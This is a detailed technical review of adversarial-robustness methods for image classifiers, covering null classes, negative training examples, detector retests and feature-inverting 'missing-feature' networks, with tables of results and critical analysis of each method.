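M = √( Σⱼ (pₜ − pⱼ)² / (K − 1) )

Training subtracts 3M from the usual loss to make M as large as possible, but only when the true class already has the highest probability. If a wrong class is ahead, increasing M could lower the true class's probability further.

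For a given pₜ, M slightly rewards an uneven split among the wrong classes, even though the aim is to widen the gap to every one of them. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.7. If the other three classes have 0.1 each, M is 0.600. If they have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, M rises to 0.613, although the margin over the strongest wrong class falls from 0.6 to 0.42. Complement entropy, by contrast, rewards an even split.

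It mainly puts more weight on images that the network already classifies correctly under attack. With two classes, the gradient on the true logit for these images is 1 + 6pₜ times that of cross-entropy alone, which makes it four to seven times as large. The gradient for other images is unchanged. MART instead puts extra weight on difficult images.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with and without the term, averaged over three runs.

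| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | With the term | TRADES | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 50.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.1% | 26.4% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 46.0% | 47.2% | 46.5% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 17.9% | 20.0% | 16.8% | 19.7% |

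The gains are modest, at 1.1 to 2.9 points, but much more convincing than MART's because they appear on every dataset and are large compared with the differences between runs. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the term helped more under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, where it added about half a point. Accuracy under SPSA also rose, from 61.1% to 62.5% on WideResNet-34-10.

The rest of the training was unchanged, so the whole gain comes from the added term. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the wrong classes, since M depends mostly on the true class's probability. Giving cross-entropy a similar extra weight on correctly classified images would be a useful comparison.

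Another regulariser from the same year shows the more familiar pattern of larger gains under PGD than under AutoAttack. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) adds a penalty to MART in two versions. On a variant of ResNet-18, the version that did better under PGD raised accuracy from 58.5% to 62.1% under a 40-step PGD attack, but only from 51.7% to 52.0% under AutoAttack. On WideResNet-28-10, the largest gains were 3.1 points under PGD and 1.0 under AutoAttack. When added to TRADES on the ResNet-18 variant, both versions lowered AutoAttack accuracy by almost a point and raised clean accuracy by more than two points.

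## Training on images that belong to no class

A classifier with K classes assigns every image to one of them, even an image that shows nothing. Some methods therefore add images that belong to no class to the training data. The network learns either to put these negative images in an extra "none of these" class or to assign them equal probability across the K real classes. The aim is to shrink the range of images that the network classifies as, say, a cat, so that small changes to a picture of a dog no longer make the network classify it as a cat.

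### Why every image gets a class

*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) calculates that there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. MNIST contains only 70,000 of them, but a digit classifier has to label all the others as digits too.

Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, call this problem "limited options". In their account, a network learns what is not a cat or a dog as well as what is, and an attack succeeds by making an image meet the "is not" criteria for its true class. The network then has to assign the image to one of the remaining classes, because it has no category for exceptions.

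Roos illustrates the problem with three-pixel images, so that every possible image is a point in a cube. The two classes are a "down ramp", with neighbouring pixels of 2/3 and 1/3, and an "up ramp", with the same values reversed. A ramp can occupy the left or right pair of pixels, and each pixel varies by up to 0.05. If the unused pixel is black, real ramps fill about 0.2% of the cube. A network trained only on ramps quickly became almost perfectly accurate, but its two classes filled the whole cube and shared a border close to many of the real ramps. Roos then replaced half the training images with random noise labelled "null". The regions for the two ramps shrank to fit the real examples closely, and the null class filled the space between them.

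Random noise works here because about 15,000 noise images can densely fill a three-dimensional cube, but they can't fill the 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits. If every pixel of a digit is black or white, the chance that a noise image is within 0.3 of it at every pixel, the usual limit for attacks on MNIST, is 0.3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴¹⁰. Noise images therefore almost never fall in the region an attacker would search, so useful negatives have to be closer to the real images.

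### Refusing is not the same as answering correctly

A network with a none-of-these class can classify an image correctly, misclassify it or reject it. Suppose one network classifies 50 of 100 adversarial images correctly and misclassifies 50, while another classifies 5 correctly, misclassifies 5 and rejects 90. If a rejection counts as a failed attack, the attack succeeds less often against the second network (5% of images, compared with 50%). But the second network also has lower robust accuracy, the share of adversarial images classified correctly (again 5%, compared with 50%). Rejection may be the better outcome if a person can check the image, but it is of little use to a system that needs an answer immediately.

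The extra class also changes what an attack should do. To produce a wrong answer rather than a refusal, the attacker has to raise a wrong real class above both the true class and the extra class. A suitable objective to maximise is

max zⱼ − max(zₜ, z₀)

where j ranges over the wrong real classes, t is the true class and z₀ is the logit of the extra class.

An ordinary attack that maximizes cross-entropy can push an image toward the extra class instead of a wrong real class. Suppose the logits are 3 for the true class, 2 for the extra class and 0 for the only wrong real class. The extra class has 88% of the probability not given to the true class, so the attack mostly raises that class's logit and may cause a refusal. If refusals count as failed attacks, the network can look robust because the attack was aimed at the wrong class.

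### NULL labels against transfer attacks

In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), Hosseini, Chen and colleagues tried to stop transfer attacks. They trained a substitute network on only 100 labelled MNIST images and made no queries to the target. Their targeted attack, when allowed 10% of the maximum possible change, transferred to an ordinary network 66% of the time.

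Their defence adds a NULL class and trains the network to give it more probability as the alterations to an image grow:

1. Train on clean images for one pass.
2. Alter validation images one pixel at a time until the network misclassifies them. The share of images misclassified by the time a given fraction of pixels has changed becomes the NULL probability for that fraction.
3. Train for 200 more passes, using either the clean image or an altered version each time, with equal probability. To make the altered version, change a random number of pixels so as to push the output towards equal probabilities for the real classes. Then train the network to give that version the NULL probability from step 2.

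The real classes share the remaining probability in the proportions of a smoothed label. On MNIST, the true class gets 90% of it. If the NULL probability is 0.5, the target is 0.5 for NULL, 0.45 for the true digit and about 0.006 for each other digit. The gradual increase in NULL probability matters because clean test images also differ slightly from the training images, and a network that rejected every slightly different image would reject many clean ones.

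The defence had little effect on accuracy on clean images, which rose from 99.35% to 99.46% on MNIST and fell from 97.77% to 97.37% on a set of German traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues count a NULL answer as a failed attack. By that measure, no attack transferred to the MNIST network. On traffic signs, the success rate was near zero when the attack changed a few pixels and below 10% when it changed all of them slightly. The network usually gave the correct label after small changes and NULL after large ones, and the attacks that succeeded made moderate changes.

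Some of the attackers could query the network while training their substitute, but most of their queries returned NULL, so they learned little about the boundaries between real classes. No attacker had access to the network's gradients, so the results are good evidence that the network resists these transfer attacks, but they don't show how it would perform against a white-box attack designed to avoid NULL.

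### Null images built from digits

Roos used three kinds of negative image for MNIST: random noise, the average of two different digits, and digits cut into square tiles and shuffled. Half of the training images were negatives. Roos trained 30 networks for each of the seven combinations of these kinds, and 30 ordinary networks for comparison. Every type of network had about 99% accuracy on clean images, though those trained with negatives were slightly less accurate.

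For the attack, Roos took one FGSM direction from an ordinary network and found the smallest step in that direction that fooled the network. Roos then gave the same altered image to the null-trained networks. Roos reports correct answers, wrong digits and refusals separately, which makes the results much easier to interpret.

Networks trained only on noise did little better than ordinary ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. Training on averaged digits prevented most wrong answers up to a perturbation of about 0.6, and training on shuffled digits did so above about 0.5. Networks trained on both almost never gave a wrong digit at any size of perturbation, but they refused nearly all images with a perturbation above 0.1, many of which people could still read. Their robust accuracy would be close to zero at the usual limit of 0.3, where an adversarially trained network can classify 92.5%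 of MNIST images correctly, even under AutoAttack.

Roos's explanation for the averaged digits also suggests a limit to the method. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. FGSM turns many of them grey, and so does averaging two digits wherever only one has ink. The network can therefore learn to reject images with grey in unusual places. This rule would be much less useful for photographs, where intermediate shades are normal. Roos notes that the method still needs tests on photographs and with PGD. The attack was also a transfer attack and was not designed to avoid the null class.

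Fan and Yezzi added a class of random noise images to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which usually raised its accuracy on clean photographs slightly, for example from 70.81% to 71.05% with three-quarters of the training data. The classifier mistook fewer than six of the 10,000 real test images for noise. Using solid-colour images instead of noise lowered accuracy. Fan and Yezzi did not run adversarial attacks on the networks that had a noise class, so these results concern only generalisation.

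### Training towards equal probabilities

*Negative-Aware Training* (Li, Jia and Jing, 2020) keeps the original K classes and trains the network to give each one a probability of 1/K on negative images. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for class j is pⱼ − 1/K, where pⱼ is the probability the network gives that class. If a ten-class network gives a picture of a mushroom a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for every other class, the gradient is 0.81 for "cat" and −0.09 for each of the rest. Training therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the other nine equally.

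One study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using images from CIFAR-100 as negatives, and measured how often the network's highest probability exceeded a threshold on images outside the ten classes.

| Test images from outside the ten classes | Ordinary training, above 0.4 | With negatives, above 0.4 | Ordinary training, above 0.9 | With negatives, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 7.2% | 55.8% | 1.8% |
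| ImageNet, reduced in size | 94.9% | 6.3% | 43.4% | 1.2% |
| Random noise | 73.6% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images fell only from 95.54% to 95.03%. But the results depended heavily on the choice of negatives. With ImageNet pictures as negatives instead, the network assigned a probability above 0.9 to 26.2% of CIFAR-100 images and above 0.6 to every noise image. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on one collection of outside images doesn't guarantee uncertain predictions on another.

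Li and colleagues' network has no built-in way to reject an image, so they do not score rejections. A user would have to set a confidence threshold and reject any image that scores below it. The paper doesn't report how many real images such a threshold would reject, and it doesn't test adversarial examples.

They also tried an extra class for the negatives, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 91%. They blame an imbalance between the many negatives and the fewer images in each real class. That explanation is surprising if they used the same mixture as in their main experiment, where 5 to 25 of the 128 images in each batch were negatives and a typical real class would have had about 11. By contrast, Hosseini and colleagues found that their NULL class gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and detecting adversarial examples than training towards equal probabilities and rejecting low-confidence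 images. The two groups used different data and negatives, so neither result settles which target is better.

### Attacks that start from outside images

A classifier with no mushroom class may give a picture of a mushroom a low confidence score, but a small change to the picture may be enough to make the score high. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) used PGD to alter images so that a classifier would confidently give them a chosen label. This differs from an ordinary targeted attack only in that the original images belonged to none of the classes.

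Raising the chosen class's probability defeats confidence thresholds because it also takes the image past the threshold. The detector ODIN rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the image before checking confidence. It caught more than 78% of unaltered outside images. After an attack with a limit of 16/255, it missed 97.4% of the attacked images made from ImageNet pictures and 99.8% of those made from MNIST digits.

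A second detector relied on a network trained to give every class equal probability on artificial outside images, much as in negative-aware training. It did better, but the share of ImageNet pictures it missed still rose from 16.5% to 47.5% under attack. Even an attack with no limit on the changes didn't bring that share close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients were uninformative, so a better search might have succeeded more often. Their results show that low confidence on unaltered outside images, which Li and colleagues measured, is weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker.

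Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images protected a network less well against attacks that started from other kinds of images. With changes limited to 8/255, targeted attacks on the network succeeded on 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet pictures and 87.9% of random noise images. The training had never required the network to resist changes to images outside its ten classes.

The same kind of attack worked on a commercial system. Sehwag and colleagues altered 30 harmless images, including digits and random noise, until a content-moderation service labelled them as explicit, suggestive, gory or drug-related. This took about 3,000 queries per image on average. An attacker could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

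One remedy combines a background class with adversarial training. The attack alters both real and outside images during training, and the network learns to give the real ones their true labels and the outside ones the background label. Adding 5,000 ImageNet pictures reduced the attack's success on other ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training with VOC12 pictures instead reduced it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over between collections. Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by at most 1 point with one outside collection and 3.1 points with four. Accuracy on real images under attack hardly changed, so the extra class helped the network reject outside images but not classify attacked real ones.

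The 7.4% is a lower bound on the remaining problem, because Sehwag and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the image a randomly chosen target label. If the target was "cat" and the network classified an altered mushroom as a truck, the attack counted as a failure, although the network should have rejected the image.

### Retests of detectors and ensembles

An attacker can also make an adversarial image imitate the signals a detector uses to identify clean images. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's logits shift unusually. According to the paper that introduced the detector, it caught 71.4% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255.

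The new attack picked a clean image x* from another class and changed the original image until its logits matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

The detector then caught only 17% of the adversarial images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the attack over random noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the adversarial images, which made it more likely to reject a clean image than an adversarial one.

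The same approach would be a natural way to test a NULL class. A clean picture of a dog has a low NULL logit, so a cat image that matched all of the dog picture's logits would also avoid refusal. Matching them may be much harder when the classifier has had adversarial training, so the background class of Sehwag and colleagues may resist this approach better than a null class trained without attacks.

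Tramèr and colleagues also broke two defences that use negative signals more directly. Yin and colleagues' asymmetrical adversarial training (2020) builds a separate detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to accept unaltered images of cats and reject images of other classes that an attack has altered to pass as cats, so each altered image is in effect labelled "not a cat". Pang and colleagues' ensemble method (2019) trains several networks together and rewards them for distributing probability differently among the wrong classes. This is meant to make an image that fools one network less likely to fool the others in the same way.

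Both defences were substantially less accurate under attack when retested than in their original evaluations, which had different weaknesses. For the per-class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues emphasise choosing an attack objective that is easy to optimise and whose value rises only as the attack gets closer to success. They also emphasise training with a strong attack, since a detector trained only on weak adversarial images may not reject strong ones. For the ensemble, the lesson is that the search for adversarial images may need more steps, more restarts or a different algorithm. Disagreement among the models about the wrong classes does not protect the ensemble if a better search can still find an image that fools it.

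### Outside images that improve correct answers

Outside images can also serve as negatives without any option to refuse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, added them to adversarial training with equal target probabilities. The loss is

L = max L_CE(x + δ, y) + α · max L_CE(x₀ + δ₀, u)

where x is a real image with label y, x₀ is an outside image, and u gives every class a probability of 1/K. An attack chooses δ and δ₀ separately, within the same limit. For an outside image, it tries to make the network confident in some class, and training then pushes the probabilities back towards equality.

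The method assumes that unrelated images share the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. If a texture that raises the "cat" logit also occurs in photographs of buildings, training on those photographs with equal targets for every class reduces the weight the network gives that texture. Lee and colleagues show this in a simple linear model with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Training on the unrelated images reduces all the weights, but those on the weak features shrink faster. The proof assumes that unrelated images contain the weak features and lack the reliable one, which is only roughly true of real photographs.

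The table shows robust accuracy at a limit of about 8/255. The third dataset contains ten ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack is again the PGD version.

| Dataset and training | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 49.92% | 50.80% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-10, with outside images | 56.77% | 52.38% | 49.98% |
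| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.69% | 54.04% | 52.83% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with outside images | 59.66% | 55.71% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.66% | 24.68% | 22.76% |
| CIFAR-100, with outside images | 30.02% | 27.85% | 25.36% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 48.77% | 48.86% | 48.34% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, with outside images | 59.03% | 54.69% | 53.83% |

These figures count only correct answers, so refusals can't inflate them. The gain under AutoAttack is 1.7 points for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points on the ten ImageNet classes. These are among the better results for any negative signal. However, Lee and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most robust on the test images, so all the absolute figures are somewhat optimistic.

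PGD still overstates the benefit. On CIFAR-10, the gain is nearly seven points under PGD but less than two under AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues raised α from 1 to 5, accuracy rose from 57.45% to 59.48% under 20-step PGD but fell from 52.65% to 51.24% under Carlini–Wagner. They suggest that outside images contain fewer of the features that stronger, more selective attacks exploit. Another possible cause is that training towards equal probabilities also makes the wrong classes' probabilities more similar on real images, which can misdirect an attack on cross-entropy but not one on the margin.

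The outside images need not closely resemble the real ones. Pictures of house numbers, cartoon characters and fashion products each raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 1.1 points under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack. For the main CIFAR experiments, Lee and colleagues used a classifier with an extra class to pick the million pictures it rated most likely to be outside the real classes.

### Shuffled patches as negatives

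*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made negative examples by damaging the training images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and combines information from all of them. Qin and colleagues shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or replaced those in the centre with patches from the edge. People could rarely recognise the results, but the networks often could. One network had 84.1% accuracy on normal ImageNet images and 57.8% when blocks of 32 × 32 pixels were shuffled within each image.

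A network trained only on shuffled pictures reached 79.1% accuracy on normal ones, so local texture is useful. But texture alone worked poorly when the style of the pictures changed. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects, the network's accuracy was 17 points lower than a normally trained network's.

Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks on normal images with their usual labels and on damaged copies with a negative loss. One version of this loss sets equal target probabilities for the damaged copy. Another rewards a large distance between the network's probabilities for the original and the copy:

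L = −‖p(x) − p(x̃)‖₂

where x̃ is the damaged copy. This version doesn't specify what the network should predict for x̃, only that the prediction should differ from the one for x.

The table includes ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other common kinds of damage to images. The last two rows are for networks that first trained on a much larger set of images.

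| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| With rotated patches, equal targets | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Larger training set | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| Larger training set, with shuffled patches, distance loss | 84.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

The gains are small but appear in most of the paper's many comparisons, and in repeated runs they were larger than the variation between runs. On a damaged version of CIFAR-100, training with shuffled patches raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%. Adding damaged copies of the training images doubles the number of images in each training step, but doubling the number of normal images instead lowered accuracy, so the larger batch doesn't explain the gains.

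Qin and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and offered no way to refuse an image. After training, accuracy on the shuffled or rotated pictures fell close to chance, as intended. The researchers did not test any adversarial attacks. ImageNet-A, sometimes described as a set of "natural adversarial examples", consists of photographs that nobody altered to fool the network under test.

They also did not test partly hidden objects, for which one of their negatives could be harmful. They made this negative by replacing about a third of each picture, at the centre, with patches from its edge. This often hides much of the object, and the negative loss then trains the network not to recognise what remains. But a network that has to identify a car behind a bush must use whatever parts are still visible.

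## Classifying by the features that are absent

Milošević and Racković built missing-feature networks by inverting the feature vector of an ordinary network just before the final layers, so that a pattern absent from the image gives a higher value than one that is present. They changed nothing else in the network, and the method needs no negative labels, no images from outside the classes and no change to the loss. They hoped it would help with partly hidden objects, such as a road sign behind a tree or another car, which people can often identify from the visible part.

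Their code has the name "negative-learning", but the method is unrelated to the negative-learning loss −log(1 − pₖ), which acts on the network's outputs.

### Inverting the feature vector

They used the small digit classifier whose convolutional layers produce 800 features, the responses of 50 filters at 16 positions each. If h is the feature vector, the next layer normally computes Wh + b, where W contains the weights of its 500 neurons and b contains their constants. The missing-feature network computes

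W(1 − h) + b

where 1 is a vector of ones. If every feature were either 0 (missing) or 1 (present), this would simply swap the two. But the features come from ReLU, which has no upper limit. Responses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 become 1, 0.5, 0 and −3. A missing feature gives the highest possible value, but a strong one gives a negative value that can be much larger in size. The inverted vector is therefore not a list of missing features, because it still contains everything the original vector did about the strong ones.

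For networks that use tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Milošević and Racković recommend reversing the sign of each feature instead.

### Four training schedules

The standard network trains for ten passes through the data, by which time it classifies about 99% of whole digits correctly. Milošević and Racković tried four ways of adding the inversion:

- Always inverted: the inversion is on from the first pass to the last.
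- Frozen and reset: after ten ordinary passes, freeze the convolutional layers, give the final layers new random weights and train them for ten more passes with the inversion on.
- No reset: do the same, but let the final layers keep their weights when the inversion starts.
- Alternating: turn the inversion on for one pass and off for the next.

The first experiments used the always-inverted network, but its filters differed completely from those of the standard network. The convolutional layers were then frozen to keep the features the same and change only how the final layers used them. The no-reset schedule was meant to preserve useful weights in the final layers. The alternating schedule was added to make sure that the order of the two kinds of training didn't matter.

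The alternating schedule worked best with a lower learning rate, because each switch otherwise changed the weights too much. If a neuron has a weight of 2 on a loop feature, a stronger loop raises the neuron's total while the inversion is off and lowers it by the same amount while the inversion is on. The changes were large because each switch reverses the effect of every weight in that layer. The paper doesn't specify whether the inversion was on or off during testing of the alternating network.

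Milošević and Racković argue that the frozen-and-reset network gets no more training than the standard one, since none of its final weights come from more than ten passes. But its final layers train on finished features for all ten passes, while the standard network's final layers start on features that are still changing. Without the reset, the final layers train for twenty passes. To isolate the effect of inversion, each schedule would need a control network that follows the same steps without inversion. The paper compares all four schedules only with the standard ten-pass network.

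### Results on cut digits and letters

Besides MNIST, the tests used two parts of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. One contains as many digits as MNIST, in the same format. The other has 47 classes of digits and letters, with 112,800 training images and 18,800 test images.

Milošević and Racković cut only the test images. They argue that partial images are unlikely to be available for training in practice, although anyone can make them by cutting whole ones, as they did for their tests. The three squares in the table are 9 × 9 pixels each. Together they cover about 30% of the image and are placed to hide important parts of the digits.

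| Test images | Standard | Always inverted | Frozen and reset | No reset | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole | 99.13% | 98.90% | 99.18% | 99.21% | 99.05% |
| MNIST, top half removed | 44.71% | 48.96% | 52.33% | 56.07% | 41.60% |
| MNIST, left half removed | 57.46% | 64.64% | 60.45% | 66.07% | 69.66% |
| MNIST, diagonal quarters removed | 52.97% | 59.59% | 55.40% | 56.01% | 62.49% |
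| MNIST, three squares removed | 40.68% | 34.62% | 41.19% | 41.73% | 46.40% |
| EMNIST digits, whole | 99.18% | 99.07% | 99.16% | 99.15% | 99.00% |
| EMNIST digits, top half removed | 49.07% | 51.34% | 54.76% | 48.70% | 48.73% |
| EMNIST digits, left half removed | 31.10% | 28.10% | 32.91% | 28.62% | 31.12% |
| EMNIST digits, diagonal quarters removed | 58.43% | 61.22% | 59.37% | 58.18% | 61.50% |
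| EMNIST digits, three squares removed | 46.78% | 49.63% | 53.90% | 48.99% | 47.44% |
| EMNIST 47 classes, whole | 87.14% | 87.62% | 87.38% | 86.78% | 87.92% |
| EMNIST 47 classes, top half removed | 20.95% | 26.97% | 26.34% | 19.32% | 26.53% |
| EMNIST 47 classes, left half removed | 22.23% | 20.02% | 22.19% | 19.50% | 24.36% |
| EMNIST 47 classes, diagonal quarters removed | 27.91% | 30.14% | 30.79% | 25.80% | 26.83% |
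| EMNIST 47 classes, three squares removed | 20.39% | 22.88% | 21.07% | 21.81% | 19.83% |

The alternating schedule produced the largest gain, raising accuracy on MNIST digits without their left half from 57.46% to 69.66%. But with three squares removed, the always-inverted network's accuracy fell from 40.68% to 34.62%, and the alternating network did worse than the standard one when the top half was missing.

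Milošević and Racković conclude that their networks outperform ordinary ones on every test except whole EMNIST digits, where they lose by 0.02 points. This is true only of the best of the four schedules on each test, and which schedule is best varies. On whole images, for example, only five of the twelve inverted networks beat the standard one.

Anyone using the method has to choose a schedule without knowing which part of an object will be hidden. Choosing the best schedule for each test gives an average gain of 5.8 percentage points on the cut images, but the best single schedule gains only 3.2. The next table shows how many of the twelve cut tests each schedule improved and its average change in points.

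| Schedule | Cut tests improved | MNIST | EMNIST digits | EMNIST 47 classes | All cut tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inverted | 9 of 12 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Frozen and reset | 11 of 12 | +3.4 | +3.9 | +2.2 | +3.2 |
| No reset | 6 of 12 | +6.0 | −0.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 |
| Alternating | 8 of 12 | +6.1 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +2.8 |

The no-reset and alternating schedules look best on MNIST, but most or all of their advantage disappears on the other two datasets. The frozen-and-reset schedule has no spectacular results but is much more consistent. The missing control matters most for this schedule, because retraining the final layers on frozen features might have helped even without inversion.

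Milošević and Racković say they tested several times to avoid coincidental results, but their tables give a single figure for each test and no measure of variation between runs. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone adds a standard error of about 0.5 points. The networks' random starting weights probably add much more, because training on whole digits doesn't directly determine how a network classifies cut ones. Two networks that classify almost every whole digit the same way can classify many cut ones differently. The standard network scored 57.46% on MNIST digits without their left half but only 31.10% on EMNIST digits without theirs. This 26-point difference, whatever its cause, is more than twice the largest gain from inversion.

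Random variation also inflates the best of several results. If accuracy on a cut test varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of four networks would beat a fifth network by about 4 points on average, even if inversion had no effect. Eleven improvements out of twelve are harder to explain by chance, but the four cut tests for each dataset presumably used the same trained networks, so the twelve results are not independent.

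### An ordinary layer can do the same

The inverted network can't represent anything that an ordinary network can't. Multiplying out its first fully connected layer gives

W(1 − h) + b = −Wh + (b + W1)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with weights −W and constants b + W1, where W1 contains the sum of each neuron's weights.

Suppose a neuron takes inverted features, each equal to 1 minus the original response. It has a weight of 2 on the inverted loop feature, a weight of −3 on the inverted corner feature and a constant of 1. If an image has a loop with a response of 0.8 and no corner, the inverted features are 0.2 and 1, so the neuron's total is 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 1 + 1 = −1.6. An ordinary neuron with weights of −2 and 3 on the original features and a constant of 0 gives the same total, −2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = −1.6. The two neurons have the same total for every other image too.

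Every missing-feature network can therefore be converted into an ordinary network that gives the same output for any image, whether whole, cut or adversarial, and the reverse conversion also works.

Negation can help a system more if the system can't already use negative weights to treat a missing feature as evidence. Chua, Coenen and Malcolm (2010) studied programs that learn if-then rules from data, and found that allowing negated features in the rules improved classification. Without negation, a rule can only check for features that are present, so it can't express "if there is no loop and no corner, the digit is a 5".

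### What inversion does to training

Since both kinds of network can represent the same classifiers, any real gain must come from training, which may lead them to different weights. Even here, part of the inversion has no effect. Networks normally start from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Writing V for −W, the inverted layer becomes

W(1 − h) + b = V(h − 1) + b

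Gradient descent changes V exactly as it would change the weights of an ordinary layer with inputs h − 1. Training an always-inverted network is therefore the same as training an ordinary network with one subtracted from every feature, apart from the random starting point. The same is true of the final layers in the frozen-and-reset schedule, so "present features minus one" describes both methods as accurately as "missing features" does.

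Inverting a tanh feature only reverses its sign, with no subtraction. A tanh network whose features are always inverted is therefore an ordinary network with a different random initialization, and the two should have the same accuracy on average.

With ReLU features, the subtraction does affect learning. The gradient for a weight is the neuron's error signal multiplied by the weight's input. The table shows in which direction, and by what relative amount, the weight V changes for features of different strengths.

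| Response of the feature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| After subtracting one | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |

In ordinary training, the weight on an inactive feature doesn't change. For example, in a simpler network whose features feed directly into the logits, a training step on a picture of a 5 with no loop leaves the loop's weight towards 5 unchanged. The network learns that loops count against 5 only from images that contain loops, such as an 8 to which it gives some probability of being a 5. Subtracting one from the loop feature makes its input −1 when the loop is absent. A step that raises the logit for 5 then also lowers the loop's weight towards 5, so the network can learn from pictures of 5s that a loop counts against 5.

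This is the best argument for the method, but the same step also lowers the weight of every other inactive feature, including those that have nothing to do with being a 5. If 600 of the 800 features are inactive and one step changes each of their weights by 0.001, those changes alone move the neuron's total for that image by 0.6. Ordinary training would leave the 600 weights unchanged. The changes also move the total by nearly as much for any other image in which most of the same features are inactive, so subtracting one acts largely like a higher learning rate for the neuron's constant.

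Inversion doesn't send new updates to the filters behind inactive features, because ReLU blocks the gradient to them in either case.

Under this account, accuracy on cut images could rise or fall. A cut can remove both support for the true class and evidence against the wrong ones, and the result depends on which loss is greater. A simple experiment would be to subtract other constants from the features, such as 0.5 or each feature's average, or to raise the learning rate for the layer's constants. If these changes gave similar gains, the idea of missing features would not be needed to explain the improvement.

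The inversion does have a real effect in the no-reset and alternating schedules, because their weights carry over when it starts or stops. The alternating network needs weights that work with both h and 1 − h, or that recover within one pass after each switch. This may discourage some kinds of overfitting, but the experiments don't separate such an effect from chance or from the lower learning rate.

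### Hidden features and absent features look alike

The example of a 5 with no loop assumes that the whole digit is visible. Under occlusion, the inverted layer receives a 1 both for features the object lacks and for features that are hidden.

Take a simplified logit for the digit 9, equal to 2 × loop + stem − 1. With both features present at full strength, the logit is 2. Covering the loop reduces it to 0. The inverted version of the same formula is

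−2 × (1 − loop) − (1 − stem) + 2

which also gives 2 for the whole digit and 0 for the covered one. Both versions count the hidden loop as evidence against 9. A method that puts more emphasis on missing features could even make this mistake worse, because occlusion produces many features that only seem to be missing. To avoid it, the network would need some information about which parts of the image are hidden, so that it could ignore the features there instead of counting them as absent.

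Cuts can also turn features on. Each of the 16 positions in the feature map covers a 16 × 16 pixel square, and these squares overlap. Removing the top 14 rows of the image blanks 14 of the 16 rows in the highest squares and two of the 16 in the lowest ones, so all 800 features can change. Where the cut crosses a pen stroke, it leaves an end or corner that wasn't in the whole digit. The inverted vector of a cut digit can therefore be wrong about which features are present as well as which are missing.

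Some of the cut digits may also be impossible to identify. A 9 without its top half can be a single stroke, much like the lower half of a 7. The paper gives no human scores, so it's unclear how close 69.66% is to the best possible accuracy.

For future work, Milošević and Racković propose a harder test that fills the removed areas with parts of another digit. They expect this to be a very strong attack on their network. Unlike blank cuts, it would add false features as well as remove true ones.

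### No evidence under adversarial attack

The 2019 experiments include no adversarial attacks, although such attacks were part of the motivation. In a talk at EuroPython, a programming conference, Milošević introduced the method by describing networks that noise can trick, but promised only "some accuracy" on a variation of MNIST. The paper leaves image noise and other attacks to future work, but suggests the method should help in some of those cases.

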